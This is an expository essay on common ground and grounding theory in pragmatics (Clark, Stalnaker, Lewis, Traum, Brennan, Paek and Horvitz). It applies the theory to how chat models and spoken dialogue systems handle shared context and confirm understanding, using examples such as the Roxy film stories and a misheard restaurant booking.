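# Common Ground and Grounding Theory as a Test of How Dialogue Systems Handle Shared Context

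## What common ground is and why it lets speakers leave things out

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation all take for granted, each knowing that the others do too. The idea belongs to pragmatics, the study of how people use language in particular situations. The psychologist Herbert Clark developed the most influential account of it with colleagues over several decades, and used it to explain how people can say so little and still understand each other. Researchers now use that account to evaluate dialogue systems, especially chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it).

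Two colleagues, Maya and Tom, are talking in an office corridor about their manager, Dana. Maya is carrying a folder of contracts. She asks, "Did she sign the one from Tuesday?" and Tom answers, "Not the last page." A passer-by would understand every word but not know what they meant. Tom takes "she" to be Dana because they were just discussing her, and "the one" to be a contract because he can see the folder. "From Tuesday" identifies a single contract only because Maya and Tom drafted it together that day and both remember doing so. Tom's answer has no subject or verb, so Maya fills them in from her question and understands that Dana did not sign the last page of Tuesday's contract. She also sees why that page matters, since people who handle contracts expect the main signature there.

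### Knowing the same thing and knowing it together

Common ground requires more than two people knowing the same thing. The philosopher Bart Geurts illustrates this with an email example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024). Betty can write to Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow, or she can send one message to both of them. Either way both men know that she is coming, but only the joint message makes it common ground between them. After the joint message, Fred can ask Barney "Where shall we take her?" and Barney will understand. After the separate messages, the same question would leave Barney wondering who "her" is, or how Fred knew she was coming.

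Clark, in a 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines common ground as everything that a set of people know, believe, perceive and assume, and believe they share. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker allows for things that people take for granted without believing them. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) proposes that something is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Accepting something here means treating it as true for some reason, so two people who grant a premise for the sake of argument have it in their common ground even if both think it false.

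The "and so on" in that definition has caused a good deal of trouble.

### The film at the Roxy

In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall examine common ground through a series of stories about a cinema. The Roxy is running a Marx Brothers festival, with a different film each night. Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" and she means *Monkey Business*. Clark and Marshall ask what Ann has to know for Bob to identify the right film.

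Ann has to know that the film is *Monkey Business*, but that isn't enough. Suppose she and Bob read the early edition of the newspaper together, and it lists *A Day at the Races*. After Bob leaves, Ann sees the late edition, which corrects the listing. She now knows the right film, but Bob will think of the wrong one when she mentions it. So Ann must also know that Bob knows the film is *Monkey Business*.

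Suppose Bob has seen the late edition and circled the correction in red, and Ann later comes across the circle. Now she knows what the film is and knows that Bob knows. But Bob doesn't know that she has seen the late edition, and will assume she is still relying on the early one and means *A Day at the Races*. So Ann also needs to know that Bob knows that she knows.

Even that is not enough. Suppose Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and then, unseen, watches Bob find her mark. She knows that he knows that she knows. But Bob doesn't know she was watching, so he thinks she believes he is still going by the early edition, and he may conclude that she means *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall add a further story involving a mirror and explain how to construct more. For each thing Ann has to know, Bob has to know its counterpart, and then Ann has to know that he does.

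With A for Ann, B for Bob and p for the proposition that tonight's film is *Monkey Business*, Ann's list runs like this:

- A knows that p.
- A knows that B knows that p.
- A knows that B knows that A knows that p.
- And so on without end.

Bob has the same list with the names swapped. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer, in *Meaning* (1972), called the state in which both infinite lists hold "mutual knowledge". Clark and Marshall point out that this makes using an ordinary noun phrase look impossible. If Ann has to check every line before she says "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", and each check takes even a little time, she will never get to say it. Yet people produce such phrases in a few seconds.

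One way out is to suppose that people check only the first few lines. When Clark and Marshall gave volunteers stories of this kind, they did seem to reason line by line, with more difficulty as the stories grew more complicated. But this is an unlikely account of everyday talk, because the lists grow fast. By Clark's count in the 2025 entry, the first four levels contain 30 propositions for two people, 120 for three, and over 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists. Children of six to eight also use phrases like "the dog" properly much of the time, yet in one study that Clark and Marshall cite, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could describe cartoons in which one person thinks about another thinking about the first one's thoughts. Clark and Marshall concede that this isn't decisive, since the cartoon task made children talk explicitly about other people's thoughts.

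Their better argument is about evidence. The best evidence Ann could have that Bob knows that she knows is that the two of them looked at the correction together. That evidence would support every line of the list at once, so she would have no reason to go through the lines.

### How a shared basis stops the regress

Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of the book *Using Language*, turns this into a definition. A proposition p is common ground for the members of a community C if and only if there is some basis b such that:

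1. every member of C has information that b holds;
2. b indicates to every member that all of them have this information;
3. b indicates to every member that p.

In Clark's example, he and his son are walking on the beach and looking at a conch shell, and b is the whole scene, including the two of them. Both perceive the scene, which satisfies clause 1. Each can see the other attending to it, so the scene also shows each of them that the other perceives it, which satisfies clause 2. Finally, the scene shows both of them that there is a conch shell between them, which satisfies clause 3, and that fact becomes part of their common ground. "Has information" is deliberately loose. Replacing it with "know", "believe", "assume" or "see" gives definitions of mutual knowledge, mutual belief and so on.

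Clause 2 stops the regress because it refers back to the basis itself. The father concludes from the scene that there is a shell. He can see that his son has the same scene in front of him, and if the son reasons as he does, the son has concluded the same thing. The son can reason the same way about the father, and the father can work that out too. They could derive any line of the infinite list this way, but they don't have to. The philosopher David Lewis, who put forward the first version of this definition in *Convention* (1969), called the list "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

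In the Roxy stories, the correction never becomes common ground because Ann and Bob have separate evidence for it, such as a newspaper that one of them read alone or a pencil mark that one saw the other find. No piece of evidence shows both of them the correction and also shows each that the other has the same evidence, as the definition requires. The definition also rules out beliefs that match by luck. Suppose Clark believes his son expects him home at six because of a note the son never read, while the son believes it because of a note of his own that Clark never got. Their beliefs agree, but neither has good grounds for thinking that they do.

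The idea is older than its name. Geurts, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*, quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce describing the regress at the beginning of the twentieth century. Lewis reached it through coordination problems, such as two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Each wants to go where the other will go, which is where the other expects him to go, and so on. Lewis used what he called common knowledge to explain how such expectations settle into conventions, including language. Schiffer used mutual knowledge to explain what it is for a speaker to mean something. In 1978, Stalnaker introduced the notion to the study of conversation as "common ground", a phrase he traces to lectures by the philosopher Paul Grice. He treated common ground as the set of possible worlds compatible with what the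 participants jointly take for granted, and an assertion as a move that rules some of them out.

Schiffer's definition calls for infinitely many beliefs, and Geurts thinks the case that anyone has them is weak, because the usual arguments show only that people would be entitled to each further belief, not that they have it. He reads Lewis as talking about *reasons* to believe. A shared basis gives people reasons at every level, and they form actual beliefs at the first few, where it makes a practical difference. That seems the most sensible reading, and it fits Clark's account well, since people need to keep only the basis in mind.

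Nobody has direct access to the common ground. Each person acts on a private estimate of it, and two people's estimates can differ without either of them noticing. Clark imagines taking the shell for a snail shell and assuming that his son does too, while the son assumes that they both see a conch. They don't discover the mismatch until Clark asks his son what he thought of the snail shell and the son says, "What snail shell?" Clark uses the term grounding for the moment-by-moment work that partners do to keep their estimates in line.

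### Where common ground comes from

Clark and Marshall sort the possible bases for common ground by how much a person has to assume beyond the evidence.

The best evidence of common ground is physical. If Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, each looking at the candle and at the other, Ann only has to assume that Bob is rational and is paying attention at the same time as she is. Talk gives slightly weaker evidence. If Ann says "I bought a candle yesterday", the candle enters the conversation much as if she had put it on the table, but she must also assume that Bob understood her and, when she mentions it again later, that he remembers. Community membership requires different assumptions. If both are educated Americans and know this of each other, Ann can assume that Bob knows who George Washington was, provided that everyone in that community does.

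Clark later grouped these sources into two kinds. Communal common ground is what people can take for granted because of the groups they belong to, such as speakers of a language, residents of a city or members of a profession. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have seen, done and talked about together. In the corridor, Maya and Tom's sense of what a contract is and where people sign it is communal, and their Tuesday afternoon of drafting is personal. Clark connects communal common ground with the memory system for general knowledge, and personal common ground with the system for events in a person's own life.

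Communal common ground depends on which groups people share. When Clark meets Ann, an eye doctor from New Zealand, they can both assume that she knows the New Zealand prime minister's name and what the country's coins look like, but not that he does. Similarly, Clark can use *fermata* with a fellow music lover or *rbi* with a fellow baseball fan, but he has to establish that they both belong to the group before he can rely on the word.

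People are good at guessing what others in their group know, though their guesses are biased towards their own knowledge. Clark describes experiments in which the psychologists Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss asked Columbia University students how many of their fellow students would recognise various public figures. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with the share who could name the figures from pictures, which ranged from 93 percent for Woody Allen to none for the financier T. Boone Pickens. But students who could name General Alexander Haig thought him much easier to recognise than other students did.

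Personal common ground separates friends from strangers. Clark illustrates this with Connie, a spy who finds out as much about Ann as Ann's friend Ben knows. Connie is still not Ann's friend, or even an acquaintance, because what she knows isn't common ground between her and Ann.

### Ways of leaving things out

A speaker who uses a definite reference, such as "the candle" or "that contract", signals that the hearer can work out which thing is meant. Clark and Marshall argue that the speaker needs good reason to believe that the hearer can readily infer, on this occasion, exactly one thing that will then be mutually known as the referent. The thing need not be common ground beforehand. Driving into an unfamiliar town, Ann can say "I wonder where the city hall is" because she and Bob both know that they are in a town and that towns of that size have one city hall. Similarly, "I bought a candle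 yesterday, but the wick had broken off" works because candles have wicks. Speakers tend to use pointing words such as "that" for things in view and proper names for things a whole community knows.

Pronouns such as "she" and "it" describe almost nothing, so hearers rely more on the situation to work out what they refer to. Clark and Marshall cite the linguist Wallace Chafe's suggestion that the referent has to be in the hearer's mind at that moment. This is why Maya could say "she" a few seconds after the talk about Dana, but would probably have to say "Dana" an hour later. Full descriptions also get shorter when partners refer to the same thing repeatedly.

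In **ellipsis**, the speaker leaves out part of a sentence and the hearer recovers it from what was just said. "Not the last page" is a complete answer to Maya's question but can't be fully understood without it.

Many sentences combine given information, which the speaker treats as already known, with new information. In "It was Harry who solved the problem," the speaker treats it as known that someone solved the problem and offers Harry as the new information. Clark and the psychologist Susan Haviland described how hearers search their memory for whatever matches the given information and attach the new information to it.

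A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many expressions that carry one. For instance, mentioning "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago" presupposes that the country has a prime minister. The usual test is to negate the sentence and see whether the presupposition remains. "John regrets voting for Nader" and "John does not regret voting for Nader" both presuppose that John voted for Nader.

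Speakers often presuppose things their hearers did not know, and usually no one objects. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know that she had a sister. But both of them know that she made the remark, and both understand that she is treating the sister as common ground. Bob only has to believe that she has a sister for this to become common ground, and he has no reason to doubt it, since people generally know whether they have sisters. Lewis named this process accommodation. It means that a presupposition does not have to be common ground before the utterance, only just after it.

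Accommodation has limits. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel in which a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The father, who did not know about the fiancé, may well believe that she has one, but he would expect to hear and discuss that news on its own. Hearers can also recognize that a presupposition is false. Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "How old is he?" Bob can correct her, or he can just give the age, in which case the conversation continues as if the baby were a boy, even though Bob does not believe it.

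Some linguists have complained that accommodation makes the theory untestable. If hearers supply a missing presupposition whenever a speaker needs it, no sentence can be out of place for lack of one. Stalnaker answers that he meant only to describe what speakers take for granted and explain it case by case, not to define a property of sentences. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the complaint still has some merit for anyone who studies real conversations, because a hearer who says nothing may have known the presupposed information already, accepted it only then, or not noticed it.

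Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the current purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. How much is required depends on what the hearer already knows, so speakers need some estimate of common ground to apply the maxim. In an experiment that Clark describes, people made that estimate for strangers. A student stopped pedestrians in Boston and asked the way to a nearby department store. When he spoke with a local accent, he got short directions. When he added that he was from out of town, or put on a rural Missouri accent, the directions were longer and mentioned more landmarks. The maxim also lets hearers infer things from what a speaker omits. From "Not the last page" Maya can gather that Dana has dealt with the other pages, because if Dana had signed nothing, Tom would have said so.

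### What a chat model has to work with

A chat model has uneven counterparts to most of these sources. Its training data give it something like communal common ground with almost everyone, but Clark, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that a chatbot belongs to no profession or town, so a physicist cannot tell from membership whether it will follow talk of leptons. Its access to shared surroundings is limited. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) reported that language models had little or no direct access to most of the kinds of context that people use. Many models now take in images and sound, but a typed chat still leaves out the corridor and the folder. The model does not retain the conversation between turns, so at each turn the software around it supplies the conversation history, a text record of the earlier turns, along with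 the new message. If the history grows too long, the software may cut or summarise the oldest part. Some products also save notes about a user from past sessions and add them to the input as a stored memory. Both sides have the history, but that is not enough to satisfy Clark's clauses. A line in it shows that someone wrote a sentence, not that the other party accepted it, and a presupposition that nobody noticed appears in the same plain text as a decision both sides agreed on. The user may have forgotten an early turn, or may be relying on one that the software has already dropped. A stored note that the user has never seen puts the model in the position of Connie the spy. So a model can have every word of a conversation in its input and still reply as if the user had agreed to something they only mentioned, or ask again about something they rightly consider settled.

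## How partners establish that they have understood each other

A person can fail to take in what someone says, just as a chat model can fail to take in a sentence in its history. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted, hear "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. In each case Ann will believe that she and Bob share something they don't. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, used this example against theories in which whatever a speaker says joins the common ground automatically, or does so unless somebody objects. On their account, the speaker and hearer must act together to add it to the common ground, a process Clark calls grounding.

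### Other things called grounding

The word "grounding" can be confusing because AI researchers use it for at least two other things. In computer vision and robotics, it usually means linking words to the perceived world, for example finding the part of a picture that matches "blue sweater". In work on chatbots, it often means tying answers to sources. The software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can draw on more than its training. In the ESSLLI workshop booklet *Conversational Grounding in the Era of LLMs* (2024), the computer scientist Kristiina Jokinen notes that people describe this as grounding the model "in the documents".

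Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, reviewed papers from 1980 to 2020 with "grounding" in the title or abstract. They found that researchers in language technology use the term for any linking of text to data or to something other than text. Most of this work is what they call static grounding. For example, when someone asks about the weather, the system takes its database as given, finds the right entry and reads it out. In dynamic grounding, the system may first ask or confirm what the person meant, and the two go back and forth until they agree on the question. The system then looks up the answer.

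Chandu and colleagues think the conversational sense of grounding includes the others, but that seems too broad, because an answer can match its source even when the partners have not understood each other. For example, a forecast for Paris, Texas, can match its source perfectly and not help someone who meant Paris, France. From here on, grounding means only what partners do to establish that they have understood each other.

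### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Schaefer's unit of conversation is the contribution, which requires two phases. In the presentation phase, A offers an utterance for B to consider, expecting some evidence that B has understood it. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, expecting A to notice it and also believe that B has understood.

Their examples come from the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of casual British conversations that researchers recorded secretly in and around universities. In one, a man asks another "how much does Norman get off". The second says "pardon", the first repeats the question, and the second answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". The first says "m" and they continue talking.

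The first man said his whole question the first time, but the second man didn't catch it. After the repeat, the second man's "oh" showed that he now thought he had understood. He could still have been wrong, and his answer let the first man check. An answer like "about six hundred pounds a month" would have shown that he took the question to be about money. The actual answer was about days, so the first man let it pass, and after four turns both could conclude that the second man had understood the question when he said "oh".

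The word "pardon" also does something more specific than report trouble. Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states that B can be in with respect to any part of what A presents:

- State 0: B did not notice that A said anything.
- State 1: B noticed, but did not hear it correctly.
- State 2: B heard it correctly, but did not understand what A meant.
- State 3: B understood what A meant.

By saying "Pardon", the second man shows that he is in state 1 for the whole sentence, so the first man repeats all of it. If the second man had asked "Norman who?", he would have shown that the problem was only the name, and a surname would have fixed it.

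When things go well, B has five main ways of showing it. Clark and Schaefer rank them roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Continued attention: B goes on looking and listening as before.
2. The relevant next contribution: B answers the question, or takes whatever step naturally follows.
3. Acknowledgement: B nods, or says "uh huh" or "yeah".
4. Demonstration: B shows what he took A to mean, for example by paraphrasing it.
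5. Display: B repeats A's words verbatim.

This creates a regress like the one at the Roxy. When B says "uh huh" to accept what A said, A has to accept the "uh huh", B has to accept A's acceptance, and so on. Clark and Schaefer argue that the regress ends because people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. In one exchange, a speaker gives a book's identification number, "F six two". The partner displays it by repeating it, the speaker acknowledges the repetition with "yes", and the partner accepts the "yes" by moving on to "thanks very much", which needs no separate acceptance.

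Moving on to the next turn counts as evidence of understanding only if that turn is relevant to the last one. In another recording, someone describing a class of students mentions a boy from Gordonstoun, a Scottish boarding school. The listener asks "what's his name then Charlie", but the speaker carries on about the other students and the listener lets the question drop. On this account, the listener did not succeed in asking the question, because the speaker's next turn was not relevant to it.

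A relevant answer can look like acceptance of a question, but the next turn may show that the answerer misunderstood it. For example, one speaker asks who evaluates a property, the other names the building society's surveyor, and the first has to say "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market".

Clark and Schaefer found these patterns throughout the corpus, but they could not test the weakest kind of evidence because the transcripts do not record gaze or gesture. Figures they cite suggest that this kind of evidence matters. Questioners followed an answer with something like "m" or "I see" 36 percent of the time face to face and 50 percent of the time on the telephone, where speakers cannot see each other nod.

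### How much understanding is enough

Partners cannot check completely that they have understood each other, so they stop checking when both believe that the hearer has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes. This standard is called the grounding criterion.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on their purpose. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan imagines Don arranging to meet Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that Michael has got the message. People want much more evidence for telephone numbers. Clark and Brennan (1991) report in *Grounding in Communication* that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back verbatim over 70 percent of the time. People give long strings in instalments,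 such as a few digits or one line of an address, and their partners repeat each one back. One caller in the paper's examples spells out a double-barrelled surname as "Persian like the carpet" and "Omo like the detergent". Partners can also have different criteria for whether something has been understood. A father teaching a five-year-old a game may keep checking long after the child thinks he has got it.

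How partners reach the grounding criterion depends on effort. Under Grice's maxims, the speaker is responsible for being brief and clear. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, instead proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that speaker and listener try to minimise their joint effort. Clark and Brennan define that effort as the work both people do from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance.

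The difference shows up in utterances that look careless. One speaker in the corpus mentions "a man called Annegra?" with a questioning tone and a short pause. The partner says "Yeah, Allegra", and the speaker adopts the right name and finishes the sentence. Without help, the speaker might have taken much longer to find the name, or been unable to. The principle also explains why people prefer to correct themselves. A self-correction takes a few words within the same turn, while a correction that the partner starts takes at least one extra turn.

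On this view, a short, vague request can be sensible if the partner can easily ask about it, which depends on the medium.

### What changes in a typed chat

Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect grounding. They call these properties constraints, though most are things a medium allows. Face-to-face conversation has the first six in the table below, and email has only the last two. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a typed chat with a language model.

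| Property | Meaning | Typed chat with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both are in the same surroundings | No |
| Visibility | Each can see the other | No |
| Audibility | They speak, and can hear timing and intonation | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives roughly as the other produces | Partly: the reply often appears as the model writes it, but the user's message arrives only when sent |
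| Simultaneity | Both can send at once | Hardly: the user may be able to stop a reply, but can't say "uh huh" during it |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes |
| Reviewability | Each can look back at the other's messages | Yes for the user; for the model, while the early turns remain in its input |
| Revisability | A sender can revise a message privately | Yes for the user; some models also draft before they reply |

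The "terminal teleconference", in which two people typed to each other over linked screens, is the closest of Clark and Brennan's seven media to a text conversation with a dialogue system.

Some grounding techniques are harder to use in a medium that lacks a property. Clark and Brennan list eleven sources of difficulty, which they call costs. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, and the addressee has to receive and understand it. Both have to deal with starting up, delays, bad timing, changing speakers, showing things to each other, mistakes, and repairs.

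Small acknowledgements take more effort in a typed chat than on the telephone. A telephone listener can say "uh huh" while the other person is speaking, but a chat user has to spend a whole turn on it. A user who has read a long reply and agrees with it will therefore normally just type the next request, as will a user who skipped half of it, so the request alone doesn't show whether the user understood the reply. Presenting information in instalments also takes extra turns. Clark and Brennan observe that people try to do more within a turn when changing speakers takes more effort. The long replies of chat models fit that pattern, though the way developers train the models must also have a lot to do with it. The user does most of the work of reading, typing and noticing mistakes, so a model that avoids asking a question to save effort has often only moved the work to a later turn.

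There is some evidence that people ground less explicitly when they type. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* compares two sets of human dialogues. In spoken conversations about planning freight trains, partners gave some grounding response to over 93 percent of substantive turns. When pairs solved a mystery in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard, they did so for 41 percent of communications. The tasks differed as well as the media, so typing may explain only part of the gap.

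### Traum's grounding acts

David Traum, a computer scientist, wanted a program that could do its own grounding, and he found the contribution model hard to use for that. Suppose a speaker says "Move the boxcar to Corning", adds "and load it with oranges", and the hearer says "ok". Clark and Schaefer would count this as one contribution, but as two if the hearer said "ok" after each part. So after "Corning", no one can tell yet whether the presentation is over, but a program has to choose its next move without waiting.

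Traum also disputes the ranking of evidence. A paraphrase shows understanding, while a verbatim repetition may show only that the partner heard the words, so he thinks demonstration should rank above display. This seems right, and it matters more for machines, since a program can echo any string it receives. He also argues that a next turn is strong evidence of acceptance only if it would make no sense without the turn before it. "Only Friday and Monday" meets this condition, but a new remark that would have fitted just as well if the partner had said nothing does not.

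His replacement, which he set out in full in his doctoral thesis, Traum (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, divides dialogue into units of content and classifies each utterance by what it does to a unit. There are seven grounding acts:

- Initiate: open a new unit.
- Continue: add related content to one's own open unit.
- Acknowledge: claim or demonstrate understanding of what the other person said.
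- Repair: correct the content, or add something to head off a misunderstanding.
- Request repair: signal a lack of understanding. Clarification requests belong here.
- Request acknowledgment: prompt the other person for a sign of understanding, as in "Got that?"
- Cancel: abandon the unit without grounding it.

A state machine then tracks each unit. It is always in one of a fixed set of conditions and moves between them by fixed rules. The initiator is the person who opened the unit, and the responder is the other person. The table gives the main moves.

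| State | What the unit still needs | Main moves out of it |
|---|---|---|
| S | Someone to open it | Initiate leads to 1 |
| 1 | Acknowledgment by the responder | Responder acknowledges: F. Responder requests repair: 2. Responder repairs: 3 |
| 2 | Repair by the initiator, then acknowledgment by the responder | Initiator repairs: 1 |
| 3 | Acknowledgment by the initiator | Initiator acknowledges: F. Initiator requests repair: 4 |
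| 4 | Repair by the responder, then acknowledgment by the initiator | Responder repairs: 3 |
| F | Nothing; the unit is grounded | A repair reopens it at 1 (initiator) or 3 (responder), a request for repair at 4 (initiator) or 2 (responder) |
| D | Nothing; the unit is dead | The same content can return only in a new unit |

If the initiator cancels, the unit moves to state D. A unit in state 1 stays there if the initiator continues or asks for an acknowledgment.

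Traum avoids the regress by stipulating that an acknowledgment in this model never needs acknowledging. He also drops the grades of evidence, so a nod and a word-for-word repetition both lead to F, and he admits that this oversimplifies. Later work restored the grades. Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, labelled about 10,000 utterances from two sets of human dialogues with Traum's acts. They rated a unit as highly grounded if the listener repeated it back, moderately grounded if the listener said "okay" or used the information, and weakly grounded if the listener just moved on. Their two annotators agreed well, with scores of 0.81 and 0.78 on a measure that corrects for chance, but had trouble telling a continuation from a repair. The acts are still in use. Jokinen and Traum (2026), in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, taught them at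 a summer school in August 2026, along with a nine-step scale that runs from "unknown" to "assumed".

### A misheard date

Suppose someone phones a restaurant's automated booking line and asks for a table for four on the thirteenth. The speech recogniser mistakes this for the thirtieth. The system says, "Sure, what time?" The caller says seven. The system says, "Seven o'clock on the thirtieth," and the caller says, "No, the thirteenth." The system replies, "Sorry, the thirteenth, at seven."

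The exchange has six turns and three units. Unit A is the original request, B is the system's question about the time, and C is the time itself. The labels follow the version of Traum's model in which new content always opens a new unit.

| Turn | What happens | Acts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caller requests a table on the thirteenth | Initiate A | 1 | S | S |
| 2 | System agrees and asks for a time | Acknowledge A, initiate B | F | 1 | S |
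| 3 | Caller says seven | Acknowledge B, initiate C | F | F | 1 |
| 4 | System repeats the time, with the wrong date | Acknowledge C, acknowledge A | F | F | F |
| 5 | Caller corrects the date | Repair A | 1 | F | F |
| 6 | System repeats the right date and the time | Acknowledge A | F | F | F |

After turn 2 the machine marks the request as grounded, although the caller and the system have different dates. "Sure" signals understanding without demonstrating it. If the system had said only "Seven o'clock, thank you" at turn 4, every unit would have ended in F and the booking would have been wrong. Traum describes F as a current best guess, and it can't be more than that because it depends on the partners' signals, which can be mistaken.

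Turn 4 could also be read as a request for repair, since Traum points out that repeating something back acknowledges it if the repetition is correct and requests repair if it isn't. On that reading, unit A moves to state 2 at turn 4. The caller's correction then moves it to state 1, as it does from F, so the dialogue ends the same way under either label.

### What a machine should show

A spoken dialogue system can fail at many stages, and the user cannot see where. To address this, Brennan and Hulteen (1995), in *Interaction and feedback in a spoken language system*, extended the four states of Clark and Schaefer's contribution model to eight for a machine: not attending, attending, hearing, parsing (working out the grammar), interpreting, intending, acting and reporting. Each state has its own kind of feedback, so the user can tell whether the system missed the words, heard them but could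 not make sense of them, or understood them but failed to carry out the task. The amount of feedback depends on the context, including how serious a mistake would be and how well the conversation has gone so far. They tried the scheme in a simulation, an informal user study and a working prototype of a voice-dialling telephone agent.

Brennan's chapter gives an example of a computer that doesn't confirm that it has carried out a command. A user types a command to copy a file, and the computer displays only a new prompt. An experienced user knows that no error message means the copy succeeded. A newcomer can't tell whether the computer copied the file, did nothing or copied something else.

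The booking system's "Sure" has the same fault. It signals success at the level of interpretation but doesn't mention the date, where the problem was.

### Asking or acting

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013; first appeared in 2000) describes Quartet, an architecture that explicitly weighs risks when deciding what feedback to give. It has four levels, adapted from Clark: whether the user is attending to the system (channel), whether the system has caught the words (signal), what the user wants (intention), and whether the two are engaged in the same activity (conversation). Probabilistic networks combine evidence from the speech recogniser, the language parser and a camera that follows the user's face to estimate how likely it is that all is well, and how likely a failure is at each level. The system then takes the action with the highest expected utility,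 meaning the best result on average given those probabilities. It can carry out the request, ask for a repeat, confirm its best guess, or step outside the conversation to troubleshoot.

Paek and Horvitz demonstrate their system as a receptionist. When a visitor asks it to contact Fred Smith, the recogniser garbles the end of the sentence, but the visitor's purpose is clear enough that the system says it will call Smith. Another visitor talks about a friend on the third floor. Recognition is poor, and the most likely goal, asking for directions, has a probability of only about one half, so the system asks the visitor to repeat. In a second program, which runs slide presentations, the system can ignore clear speech when the speaker has turned to face the audience. If the user keeps rejecting its guesses, it goes on confirming for a few turns until troubleshooting becomes the better option.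 These are all sample interactions with prototypes. Paek and Horvitz built the first networks by hand, and the paper has no controlled comparison with a simpler system.

The core of the method is arithmetic that anyone can do for the booking line. Let p be the probability that the system has the right date, C the cost of getting it wrong, and c the cost of asking, with both costs in seconds of the caller's time. If the system goes ahead, it loses (1 − p) × C on average. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it loses c. So asking is worth it when

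(1 − p) × C > c

With p at 0.9 and a question that takes five seconds, asking pays only if a wrong date would waste more than fifty seconds.

A question doesn't always settle the matter, and a quicker option is to include the date in the next question, as in "What time on the thirtieth?" A caller who is paying attention will object if the date is wrong. In an invented example, this adds one second and leaves a 3 percent chance of error, while asking outright takes five seconds and leaves 1 percent. The pattern doesn't depend on these exact values. The table shows the expected loss in seconds at turn 2.

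| If the date is wrong, it costs | Just go on | Put the date in the next question | Ask outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (the caller corrects it later in the call) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 2 minutes (the caller has to ring back) | 12.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 30 minutes (the party turns up on the wrong night) | 180.0 | 55.0 | 23.0 |

Each option is best in one row. A system that always asks wastes the caller's time in the first case, and one that never asks does badly in the third.

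Traum, working with Pierre Dillenbourg, proposed a formula for the same choice that multiplies the importance of grounding something by how much an act would improve its grounding, then divides by the cost of the act. He called it an initial attempt, and the booking line shows one problem with it. In the thirty-minute case, slipping the date into the next question scores 0.07 × 1,800 ÷ 1, or 126, and asking about it outright scores 0.09 × 1,800 ÷ 5, or about 32. The formula therefore favours slipping the date in, although the caller is better off being asked outright.

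Estimating p and C is hard. A speech recogniser gives some measure of confidence in the words, but a typed request can be legible and still leave open what the user wants. The calculation also looks only one step ahead, so it undervalues a question that helps only in combination with another. Paek and Horvitz accept this as a reasonable approximation when their system chooses what evidence to look for next. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a system that plans further ahead. It keeps a list of what the user may want, updates its beliefs about these candidates after each reply, and chooses between asking again and committing based on the long-term effect of each.

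C also changes during the conversation. Jokinen and Traum advise correcting a mistake as early as possible, because it takes less time then. At turn 4 of the booking call, a wrong date still takes only a few seconds to correct. Once the system has made the booking and the caller has hung up, the caller can lose the whole evening, so the system has to repeat the date before it makes the booking.

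## Experiments with human pairs, and the dispute over what they show

People who talk repeatedly about the same things can save effort by reusing phrases that worked before, a benefit that a caller making a single restaurant booking doesn't get. Since the 1960s psychologists have measured this saving with reference games, in which one partner (the director) describes items so that the other (the matcher) can pick them out. The experimenters know which item the director means, so they can count misunderstandings directly, while someone reading a transcript has to guess at them from the next turn.

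### Shorter descriptions, fewer turns

Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer published the early experiments in 1964 and 1966. According to *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004), one participant described four abstract drawings so that a partner could put the same drawings in the same order. The same few drawings came up repeatedly. One participant first called a drawing "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", then "the inverted martini glass", then "the martini glass", and finally "the martini".

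This was a problem for a theory that the psychologist David Olson proposed in 1970, which held that speakers say just enough to distinguish a thing from the alternatives in view. The alternatives were the same each time, so the description should have stayed the same. Krauss and Weinheimer also had some participants talk to a partner who could say "uh-huh" or "which one?", while others spoke into a tape recorder for a future listener. The average description fell from ten words to two with a live partner but did not get shorter with the tape recorder. The tape recorder result may be slightly overstated, since Galati and Brennan (2010) cite later work by Michael Schober in which speakers did shorten their descriptions for a silent listener or a machine, though much less. Either way, a speaker's own practice with a phrase explains only part of the shortening.

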